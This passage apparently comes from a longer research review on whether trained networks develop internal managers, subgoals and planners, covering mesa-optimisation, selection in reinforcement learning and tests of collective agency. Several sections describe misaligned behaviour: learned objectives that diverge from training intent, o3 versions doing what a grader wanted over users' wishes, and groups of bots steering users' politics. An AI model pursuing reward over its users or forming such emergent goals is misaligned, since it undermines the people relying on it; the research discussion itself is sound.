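The option-critic includes a manager from the start, but training on reward alone often fails to make that manager useful. Continuing the current option is never worth more than choosing again, so training pushes the option to stop whenever another looks even slightly better, and nothing pushes it to last longer. Harb and colleagues later added a penalty for switching, and Shen and Henderson's controller for expert networks uses the same remedy.

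### Subgoals in a network that only predicts

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google began with prediction instead of reward. They built two simulated courses where an agent must visit coloured squares in a particular order, and a wrong colour ends the attempt. The first is a 7×7 grid with eight colours and four walls, where the agent moves one square at a time. The second is smaller and has four colours. Its agent is a four-legged robot called the ant, which must also learn to walk by setting the force at each of its eight joints.

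The team trained networks from scratch on records of expert agents completing these courses. The records included what an agent observed and did at each step, but not its rewards or goals. The team used a small transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant. Both learned to predict the agent's next action, and usually its next observation.

A network can predict an agent's next step better if it infers where the agent is going. Linear probes suggest that the networks did this. On the grid there were four subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours, and probes on the transformer's early layers identified the current one about 30 percent of the time. Accuracy jumped to about 50 percent halfway through the network. Even an ideal observer would often be wrong early on, because an agent heading for red may take the same first steps as one heading for green. The probe became more confident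 of the right subgoal as the agent's later steps made its destination clearer.

To find out whether they could use this to direct the network, the researchers trained a small controller for each subgoal $g$. A controller is a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the residual stream $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

The researchers trained the controllers with labels for the subgoals and kept the network's own weights fixed. They then gave the network a harder task and switched on the right controllers in the right order.

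The grid test course required six subgoals in a row, while the courses in the training records had three. The ant test course required four, compared with three in training. None of the transitions between subgoals in either test course appeared in the training courses. The controlled networks still completed both test courses with a high success rate, as long as the controller was near the middle layer.

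A subgoal was easiest to read and easiest to change at different points in the network. Probes could read it from the middle to the end, but the controllers that changed it worked best in the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves. If so, a change near the end would come after most of that conversion, although the subgoal would still be readable there.

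These experiments show that the networks learned to represent subgoals and that a small, simple change can make them pursue one. The experiments are weaker evidence about how a network behaves without a controller, because the researchers trained the controllers specifically to produce the right actions. Without one, the networks reproduced sequences like those in their records and didn't produce new combinations of subgoals. They had learned the skills but seemed to lack anything that could put them together in a new order.

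The subgoals emerged in the sense that nobody labelled them for the network. But the experts in the records were already pursuing those subgoals one after another, so the structure was in the data. This leaves open whether a network would invent useful subgoals for a task it had never seen anyone do.

### A second network that learns when to switch

The team next added a component to do the choosing, which they call a metacontroller. At each step it does the following:

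1. It reads the residual stream at the middle layer and updates a running summary of what has happened.
2. It proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers that can represent a subgoal.
3. A gate $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the new code replaces the old one.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code into a controller matrix, which changes the stream as before.

The third step is

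$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

Suppose the current code is a single number, 2, and the proposal is 10. With the gate at 0.01, the code becomes 2.08 and the agent carries on as before. With the gate at 0.99, the code becomes 9.92 and the agent in effect has a new subgoal.

The researchers froze the first network and trained the metacontroller to improve that network's predictions of the experts' actions. A second term in the loss penalised the metacontroller for putting too much information into its codes. During this training, the gate could use only the past, but the part that proposes codes could see the whole record, including the agent's later actions, because an agent's goal often becomes clear only afterwards.

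The metacontroller's gate learned to stay near 0 most of the time and jump to nearly 1 when the agent changed subgoal, although training did not indicate where one subgoal ended and the next began, and the loss did not directly penalize frequent switching. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the resulting division into subgoals as essentially perfect.

The results for the codes are less impressive than those for the timing. When the researchers inserted a code for "go to blue" partway through the ant's walk, it reached its goal 36 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. Another code raised success from 10 to 24 percent on a transition missing from the training courses. The team had collected these codes from noisy random samples, which may account for some of the failures.

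The most informative result on whether managers emerge is a failure that occurred when the researchers trained the first network and the metacontroller together, instead of freezing the first network. The metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very start. The option-critic fails in a similar way when one option takes over the whole task. The joint system still minimised its loss, but without a manager that chose one subgoal after another. The useful division of labour appeared only when the researchers trained the two parts in separate stages.

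### Learning a long task from one reward

Finally, the team tested whether the metacontroller could learn a new task by trial and error. The agent received one reward, only if it completed the whole test course. If the original network chose its own actions, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. A manager that chose six subgoals at random from the four on the grid would succeed about once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts, if the network carried out each subgoal reliably. For the ant's sequence of four subgoals, the figure is once in 256.

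In what Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, a new policy proposes the codes using only past information. Rewards train this policy while everything else stays fixed. It chooses a new code only when the gate opens, so it makes a few decisions per attempt instead of dozens or hundreds. The table compares this method with the alternatives, all of which had up to a million attempts to learn from.

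| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on individual actions | Failed to learn |
| CompILE, an earlier method that finds subgoals without using a trained network's activity | Failed to learn |
| Internal reinforcement learning with a new code at every step | Some early success, but failed to learn from it |
| Internal reinforcement learning after training both parts together | Success stayed near zero |

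The results come from 30 runs per method. The ant's scores are relative to the expert's, and the expert completed only 70 percent of the test courses.

The version that chose a new code at every step helps separate the two advantages of subgoals. It could find the reward, so choosing codes helped with exploration even when subgoals didn't last. But it couldn't learn from its successes, probably because each one involved too many decisions to tell which had mattered.

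After this training, the metacontroller qualifies as a manager because it selects what the rest of the network does, and in what order, to reach a goal. The subgoals emerged from training, but the researchers gave the metacontroller its position by designing it, connecting it to the middle layer and freezing the network beneath it. Developers who use rewards to train an orchestrator for a group of AI systems likewise choose the manager before training starts. Kobayashi and colleagues also caution that their environments were simple and controlled, and leave tests on larger models to future work.

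Reinforcement learning without any such addition can produce some of the same abilities. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes recurrent networks that learned to forage in simulated arenas whose layout kept changing. The networks had no built-in planner, but they explored systematically, remembered patches of food and showed what the researchers call implicit future planning. Heading for a remembered patch is much like pursuing a subgoal, but further evidence is needed to establish that one part of the network chose the patches and directed the rest.

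### Why training might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that training could produce a planner that nobody designed. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works, so a bottle cap isn't an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle. The person who invented it did all the searching for a good design.

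Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser.

The argument concerns where training's effort has the greatest effect. Suppose that a network has to cope with $N$ situations that each need a different response, and that training has a fixed budget $P$ of optimisation to spend. It can spend part of the budget, $x$, on a general search procedure that helps in every situation, and divide the rest among the separate responses. If the search procedure contributes $f(x)$ whenever the network runs it, the total benefit in each situation is

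$$\frac{P-x}{N} + f(x)$$

For example, suppose a network divides a budget of 1,000 equally among the situations it faces, and a search procedure would use 200 of that budget but contribute 50 in every situation. With two situations, separate responses alone are better, at 500 each compared with $400+50=450$ with the search procedure. With ten situations, the search procedure is better, at $80+50=130$ each compared with 100. In this invented case the two options are equal at four situations, and the general procedure becomes more useful as the tasks become more varied.

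Limited capacity also favours learning to search. A network with few weights can't store a separate response to every position in Sokoban, but it can store a short procedure for working one out. Hubinger and colleagues note that the network still has to be large enough to contain the search procedure, and that training has to be able to reach it by small steps. They also point out that a search takes time to run, so a design that allows little computation per answer favours stored responses.

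The argument fits the Sokoban network, which uses a small set of rules to extend routes anywhere on the board. It also fits the model of the prefrontal cortex that learned how to learn when its tasks kept changing. Both networks could repeat a computation many times. Most language models can do this only by writing text and reading it back.

A learned search may also have the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour would be the same in either case until it entered a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The training score depends on what the network does, so objectives that lead to the same behaviour during training get the same score.

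### Heuristics and the meaning of "search"

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 AI safety research programme, accepts much of this argument but expects a messier result. It compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search through possible continuations and relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of slower calculation. The post predicts that trained networks will mostly work this way, using a large collection of heuristics that imitate parts of a search.

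One reason is that a standard transformer can't run the same layer repeatedly while processing a token, so a procedure that repeats a step would need a new copy of that step for each repetition, in successive layers. A network with 40 layers could fit at most 40 such steps, and the same weights might be more useful as heuristics. The post adds that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, still plays very well without its built-in search. This could mean that heuristics are enough, or that the network looks ahead internally. The chess experiments on Leela found that at least one network of this general kind does look ahead.

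The post predicts that networks trained to solve mazes or similar puzzles will not rediscover textbook procedures. The Sokoban network is partial evidence against this, since it extends routes from both ends by repeatedly applying the same rule. But that network is recurrent, and the post says its own argument would need rethinking for recurrent designs. The post also predicts that a general-purpose model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search procedure could serve for both. No study cited here has run that exact test, but Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they traced separate mechanisms for choosing articles and rhymes.

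Readers of the post disagreed about how general the learned procedures are. One cited experiments in which transformers learned a new function from examples in their input, with accuracy closely matching that of a small network after 5,000 steps of gradient descent, and argued that simple heuristics couldn't explain this. But the transformers could have reached similar accuracy through different steps, so the evidence for an internal search is at most suggestive.

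It is also hard to decide what counts as search. According to the post, an attention layer could technically satisfy the definition because it scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them, but this is an unhelpful way to describe a transformer. The same problem arose in the Sokoban research. Taufeeque and colleagues at first doubted that their network searched and later called it a mesa-optimiser, mainly because they had learned more about the mechanism. A strict reader could still object that the mechanism contains no explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

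Bush and colleagues' test for planning avoids some of this problem because it allows any method of predicting consequences. It still leaves borderline cases, such as a heuristic so well adapted to consequences that it serves the same purpose as a prediction.

### The whole model or a part of it

A convincing argument that training produces mesa-optimisers wouldn't settle whether it produces managers. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean a whole network that runs an optimisation process, and they warn against reading it as the name of a subsystem or a smaller agent inside the network. Such a network could search extremely well with the work spread evenly across all its parts. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* goes further and argues that researchers shouldn't expect to find a separate "optimiser module" in current designs.

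The best reason to expect training to separate choosing skills from carrying them out, as a manager requires, is probably reuse. If many tasks use the same five skills in different orders, a network can store each skill once and choose the order separately, which takes far fewer weights than storing all 625 four-skill sequences. This applies the limited-capacity argument to subgoals. If it is right, managers should be most common where tasks share skills but use them in different orders.

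Kobayashi and colleagues used courses of exactly this kind, yet the separation disappeared under joint training. Their networks may have been large enough, and the training courses few enough, that the networks didn't need it. The grid had only 16 different courses, far less variety than the argument requires. The result is therefore evidence against a manager appearing easily, but it doesn't rule out one appearing in smaller networks or with more varied courses.

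A commenter on the post suggested that training might instead produce general-purpose circuits for predicting and solving problems, which many other parts of the network use when they need them. The network would then contain an identifiable planner with no authority over the other parts. Those parts would determine when the planner was used, much as people in an office decide when to use a shared calculator.

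### What varied rewards select for

Newer research treats the effect of reinforcement learning as a kind of natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ measures how strongly selection favours that attempt, and bars denote averages. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait do better than the others.

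Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and begins 20 of them by listing subgoals. Ten of those 20 succeed, and so do 20 of the other 80. If training copied only the successful attempts, the share that list subgoals would rise from 20 percent to 10 in 30, or 33 percent. The equation gives the same answer. The covariance is $0.10-0.2\times0.3=0.04$, and dividing it by the average success of 0.3 gives a rise of about 13 percentage points. Real training takes much smaller steps. The trait would spread just as fast if listing subgoals had no effect and was only more common in better attempts. In its toy experiments, *Trait Hitchhiking* kept the reward the same and varied how strongly a trait was correlated with good actions and how common the trait was at the start.

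*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and several other organisations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that training on more varied tasks, with the same total amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments.

A simple count makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, divided evenly among environments. With ten environments, a skill that works in only one of them gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can benefit from all 1,000. With 100 environments, the narrow skill gets only ten, while the general strategy still gets up to 1,000. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' argument about dividing a limited amount of optimization among many situations, but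 it concerns the course of training as well as its result.

In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, what training produces depends both on how far a pattern of thinking leads to behaviour that gets it selected and on how likely that pattern was to begin with. *Physics of RL* explores this trade-off in a toy model of reward-seeking, in which an AI system reasons about what will earn reward instead of simply doing the task. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before the reasoning dominates. The boundary between training where it dominates and training where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

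Varied training may not always produce a network with a general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives, as the later training of language models often does. It distinguishes networks that develop a general strategy, networks that learn a separate policy for each kind of environment, and networks that keep replacing one strategy with another. The outcome depends partly on whether the network can tell the environments apart. If it can, separate policies may work well enough, and nothing forces it to develop a general strategy.

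The evidence from actual language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted, which suggests that reinforcement learning had strengthened reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so both results could be right.

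These studies bear on managers only indirectly, because reward-seeking is a strategy and a manager is a way of organising the parts that carry one out. If variety favours general strategies, it may also favour choosing among reusable subgoals. But training scores the network's behaviour, and a network could behave this way without a separate part to do the choosing.

*Trait Hitchhiking* also points out that a trait can't become more common if no attempt ever shows it, however strongly it would correlate with reward. Kobayashi and colleagues' ordinary reinforcement learning ran into nearly the same obstacle. The network completed the new course about once in a million attempts, so the reward had almost nothing to strengthen. The network would have succeeded far more often by trying new combinations of subgoals, but it hardly ever did. Language models have a better starting point because the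 text they learn from contains many written plans. They already break problems into steps in some of their attempts, so reinforcement learning can make that habit more common from the first update.

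## When a collection counts as one agent

A network can carry out a search even if no single part of it does. Likewise, a group might pursue a goal that none of its members has. People already speak of firms and countries as if each were one agent, and this often helps them predict what those firms and countries will do.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test of collective agency. A group passes if a simpler model, in which one agent pursues one goal, correctly predicts how the group responds when someone changes its circumstances. Because the test concerns only behaviour, a jazz ensemble or a school of fish might pass without a leader, and a market might pass even though buyers and sellers want different things.

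### Games whose rules can change

The test starts from a causal game, which is a diagram of who makes which decisions, what those decisions affect, and what each decision-maker wants. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give an example with one player, a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

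$$0.75\times0.9 + 0.25\times0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

The diagram also includes the rule behind each event, which researchers call its mechanism. Here the mechanisms are how slippery the ice is, how often the cheese is on each side, and how the mouse chooses. An experimenter can change one of them, give the mouse time to learn about the change, and see whether how it chooses also changes. For example, if the experimenter makes the ice so slick that the mouse slips three times out of four, a mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left, because it will then probably end up on the right. A mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right would keep choosing right.

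Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe.

Jørgensen and colleagues make the goal explicit. In the main version of their test, a part of the system is an agent with a given goal if its rule is always a best response, meaning no other rule would do better on that goal, given the rules everything else follows.

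### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

The other ingredient is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. A driver's model of a car might include the pedal and the speed but leave out the fuel and the gears. The model is a good abstraction if it correctly predicts the effect of changing anything it includes.

Comparing two models requires two translations. One, $\tau$, turns events in the detailed model into events in the simple one. The other, $\omega$, turns changes to the detailed model's mechanisms into changes to the simple model's mechanisms. Let $M$ be the detailed model with events $V$, let $M^*$ be the simple model with events $V^*$, and let $y$ be a change to the mechanisms in $M$. In slightly simplified notation, the consistency condition is

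$$P_{M;\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{M^*;\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

For the left side, a researcher makes the change in the detailed model, waits until every member has settled on a best response, and translates the result. For the right side, the researcher translates the change first and then lets the single agent respond. The two sides must give the same probabilities for every change that $\omega$ covers, and when there is no change. If the group could settle in several ways, the simple model must allow the same possibilities.

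### The actor and the critic

The clearest example is actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the goal of getting reward. Training adjusts the critic only to make its predictions more accurate, so it scores as well for correctly predicting a low reward as a high one. The actor follows the predictions whether or not they are right.

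Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to choose between two corridors. The left corridor leads to room A 90 percent of the time and to room B 10 percent of the time. The right corridor leads to A 20 percent of the time and to B 80 percent. The robot finds a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 in room A and 0.7 in room B. The critic's most accurate predictions are the average rewards:

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.9\times0.3 + 0.1\times0.7 = 0.34$$
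$$Q(\text{right}) = 0.2\times0.3 + 0.8\times0.7 = 0.62$$

The actor therefore goes right. Suppose someone then raises the probability of a reward in room A to 0.9 and lowers it in room B to 0.4. At first the critic's predictions stay the same, so the actor keeps going right, which now brings an average of only 0.50. Because the predictions no longer match the rewards, training corrects them to 0.85 for left and 0.50 for right, provided that the robot sometimes tries the left corridor. The actor then switches to the left.

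The simpler model has a single agent, which picks the corridor with the highest true average reward, and no critic. The table compares the two models once the critic has caught up.

| Situation | Prediction for left | Prediction for right | Actor's choice | Single agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.62 | Right | Right |
| New rewards | 0.85 | 0.50 | Left | Left |
| Original rewards, corridors swapped | 0.62 | 0.34 | Left | Left |

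Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and the single agent make the same choice for all possible rewards and all possible effects of the two actions. An accurate critic's predictions are the true average rewards, so the actor makes the same comparison the single agent would, and the actor and critic together maximise true reward.

This solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had described. If an analyst draws the system with the critic as its only agent, the standard method for reading such diagrams implies that the system has no incentive to influence which state it ends up in or what reward it gets. That is wrong, because the robot works its way to the better room. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that modeling the whole system as a single agent is also accurate, and the later paper explains why. This matters for AI safety because someone who examines the parts one at a time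 can miss a goal that belongs to the combination.

The match holds only in the settled state, which is all the theory describes. While the critic is catching up, the robot isn't maximising reward. The simple model also has no counterpart for the critic, so it can't represent the effect of freezing the critic's predictions. With those predictions frozen, the robot would keep going right no matter how bad that became.

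### Members with the same goal

The actor and critic form a collective agent without sharing a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues also describe two agents that share a goal but still fail the test. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ.

If both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. The single-agent model therefore leaves out one of the ways the pair can settle, and the consistency condition fails. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the condition holds. So whether a group is a collective agent can depend on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

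The method in *Discovering Agents* groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it classes a human and a robot that share a goal as one agent. Kenton and colleagues list this as an error they hope to fix.

### What fixed weights rule out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out some collective agents. They first have to exclude trivial agents, because anything is a perfect agent for a goal that gives every outcome the same score, since no action could do better. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour in a given situation can change when mechanisms elsewhere change.

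They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member's rule stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The proof assumes that every change in the simple model can be made by changing something in the detailed one, and that the simple model never merges different inputs to the group's decision into one.

Merging different conditions into one category can make a fixed rule look like a changing one. Suppose a road crew always sends ploughs when it snows and pumps when it rains. In a model that records only "bad weather", the crew would appear to adopt a new policy as the climate warmed, gradually replacing ploughs with pumps, even though its rule had stayed the same and only the mix of snow and rain had changed.

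The result seems to apply directly to trained networks, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent by their definition. They say the process that trained it is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They make a similar argument about thermostats. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one.

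But a network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. The small network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick trained on pairs of levers went on learning which lever was better after they froze its weights. The result applies if a researcher treats the network as one fixed rule whose input includes everything that has happened so far, but not if the researcher treats its current strategy as the rule, because that strategy changes as the network learns about new levers. Both ways of modelling the network are reasonable, so the proof gives little assurance that a group of frozen networks won't pursue a goal together. Under the first, it shows that any adjustment has to come through the information the networks receive.

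### Countries as single agents

To measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. If country $c$ pollutes by $q_c$ and the total is $Q$, then citizen $i$ of that country gets

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

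where $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from person to person. The experimenters then lowered some citizens' values of $a$, as a tax or a campaign might, and recorded the new pollution levels.

The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose goal has the same form, with values $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ for the whole country. When every country is making its best response to the others,

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

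Suppose there are two countries, where $A/B$ is 10 in the first and 6 in the second, and $D/B$ is 0.5 in both. The first country then emits 3 units of pollution and the second emits 1. If a tax lowers the first country's $A/B$ to 8, its pollution falls to 2.25 and the second country's rises to 1.25. The untaxed second country pollutes more because the world total has fallen, so each additional unit it emits does less harm. A model that treats countries as agents can predict such reactions.

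A neural network learned the translation $\omega$ from 1,000 changes to citizens' preferences, and the team tested it on 500 others. The table compares the network's error with that of a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution levels.

| Voting method | Model's error | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
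| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves), citizens report their preferences and the country adopts the level with the highest total benefit, with payments that make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The sum of the citizens' formulas has the same form as each individual formula, so under VCG the country matches the simple model exactly, and the small remaining error comes from the learned translation. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator method, it follows the preferences of one citizen drawn at random.

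The VCG result is sound because it rests on a proof. The median result of 88.6 percent is weaker evidence of agency than it appears. For any pollution levels, some choice of $A_c/B_c$ makes them the countries' best responses, and the neural network could set those values using every citizen's change. A low error may therefore show only that pollution depends on the changes in a predictable way. A comparison with a network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, would show how much assuming a goal improved the predictions. Similarly, the simple model fails under a random dictator because the draw cannot be predicted from the citizens' preferences. If the dictator were the same every time, each country would fit the model perfectly.

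### Whether agency depends on the observer

Tests of agency have a general problem if the tester can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Requiring non-trivial agency excludes the rock, but a system that responds to changes might still fit many goals. A convincing test would fix the goal first, then predict how the system will respond to a change that wasn't used to choose the goal.

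Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency always depends on a frame, a set of choices that an observer makes before measuring anything. They take four standard conditions for agency and argue that each needs such a choice:

- An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but observers can draw the boundary in different places. A person feeling their way with a stick might or might not include the stick.
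- It must be the source of its actions, but whether it appears to be depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model.
- It must have a goal, and the observer needs some principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones.
- It must adapt, but a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adapting on one definition and not on another.

Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames for later work. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a concrete case in which researchers can write essentially the same causal model with or without separate variables for the mechanisms, but the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in only one version.

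The causal test of collective agency has the same dependence, because a researcher has to choose the variables and both translations. I don't think this makes the verdicts arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but it is a matter of fact once an observer has chosen one. Likewise, once a researcher has fixed the variables, translations and goal, the predictions are either right or wrong. Some frames are also more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between them. Two researchers who disagree about whether a group is an agent should therefore first check whether they have drawn the same boundary around it.

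### What philosophers ask of a group

Many philosophers would say this test leaves out the most important condition. Michael Bratman and others base acting together on shared intentions, which require members to have certain attitudes towards each other and their joint activity. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs each intend that they do it together, and adjust to each other because of that intention. The actor and critic have no such attitudes, so on this account they don't act together, even if a single goal predicts the result well.

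Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a different account that doesn't require shared intentions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that any agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. A company can meet these conditions even if its directors disagree about what it should do. Shared intentions aren't enough to make a group an agent either, since List still counts individual workers as the agents when they strike together.

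List comes close to the causal test by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an intentional agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. But List's argument that group agency is real requires more: social scientists must be unable to make sense of the group's behaviour without treating it as an agent. Firms and states plausibly meet this standard, while the pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't. The actor-critic system is a harder case because the single-agent model predicts it well, but so does the detailed model, which is already short and easy to understand.

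*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's idea to AI systems. It suggests that many of them could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, either by design or through markets for AI services. It argues that if specialised systems are more efficient, they will need to coordinate, and group agency could easily emerge from that coordination. This is a forecast, and on List's account coordination alone wouldn't be enough for group agency, as the example of the striking workers shows.

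### Groups that can't rank all their options

Some groups behave consistently without a single goal. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. It never pays for a series of trades that ends with the pizza it started with, so nobody can exploit it that way. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, and suggested that such committees might describe markets and human minds better than a single goal does.

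Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that such a committee would not stay as it was. Their example gives two members these scores:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. No single scale fits these choices, because if "no preference" meant an equal score, anchovy would have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal as well.

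The vetoes can keep both members from a better outcome. If the committee has mushroom and can get pepperoni only by changing to anchovy first, it refuses that change and keeps mushroom. To avoid this, the members can sign a contract under which each sometimes gives up a veto. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less. If this moves 10 percent of the outcomes from mushroom to pepperoni, each member gains an average of 0.1 points. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that groups like this have an incentive to keep signing such contracts until the group behaves as a single agent with a single goal. They acknowledge that the argument needs more work, for instance when the members have different beliefs about which offers will come.

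*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* responds with a proof that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid choosing a plan that is worse than another available plan, provided it plans ahead and compares whole plans. If such an agent knew that it could get from mushroom to pepperoni only by way of anchovy, it would rule out keeping the mushroom pizza but could still end up with either of the others. But the theorems apply to an agent that controls its whole plan, and a committee may not have that control. Once John had accepted anchovy, David could veto the change to pepperoni. To follow the better plan, the two would need a way to bind each other, which the contract provides.

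If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a group could become a collective agent through agreements among its members, without anyone taking charge. Their argument applies to members that already have their own goals and can make binding agreements, which is much more than anyone has shown for the modules inside a network.

### Why a collective agent need not have a manager

In the actor-critic system, the critic comes closest to being a manager, because the actor depends on its predictions. But the critic only supplies scores, and it would supply the same scores even if nothing acted on them. The actor selects the robot's actions, but not the critic's. The goal of getting reward belongs to the pair as a whole.

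The voting countries show even more clearly that a group can be an agent without a manager, and that having someone in charge at every moment doesn't make a group a good example of an agent. Under the VCG voting rule, a country behaves exactly like one agent although no citizen is in charge. The designers built the rule, but it only combines the citizens' preferences and doesn't direct what they do. A country with a permanent dictator would also behave exactly like one agent, but one person would choose its goal. The causal test gives the same result for both countries. If the country draws a new dictator for each decision, someone is always in charge, but the country as a whole no longer follows one steady goal.

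A commenter on *Why Subagents?* raised the same gap between behaviour and structure. They worried that the argument showed only that a mind could behave like a committee, whereas people who talk about subagents usually mean that the mind really contains them. Someone conjectured in reply that evolution would favour real subagents, because most other designs would waste resources. A theorem about preferences can't establish this, because it is a claim about how minds developed.

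An investigator would have to intervene on the two countries' members to tell the countries apart. Removing one voter among hundreds would barely change a VCG country's goal, while replacing a permanent dictator could completely change a dictatorship's goal. Similarly, a single goal that predicts everything a trained network does is good evidence about the network as a whole, but only experiments on its parts can show whether one of them directs the others.

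## Groups of AI systems that work together

The parts are easier to experiment on when each is a complete AI system, because researchers can replace a member or change its instructions without decoding any internal activity. But researchers have mostly studied how well such groups perform, and much less whether one member comes to direct the others.

### Abilities and goals that no member has

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous. The term means that a group might acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, one narrow system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules, and a third work out how to synthesise chemicals. Together they might be able to design dangerous compounds, although none could do so alone.

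Hammond and colleagues illustrate an emergent goal with a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out content that users dislike, but together the bots might steadily push users towards particular political views. To judge whether a group has a goal, they use Dennett's test of whether assuming one helps predict the group's behaviour. It may be unreasonable to say that a single termite wants to build a mound, for instance, but assuming that the colony has this goal helps predict its behaviour well.

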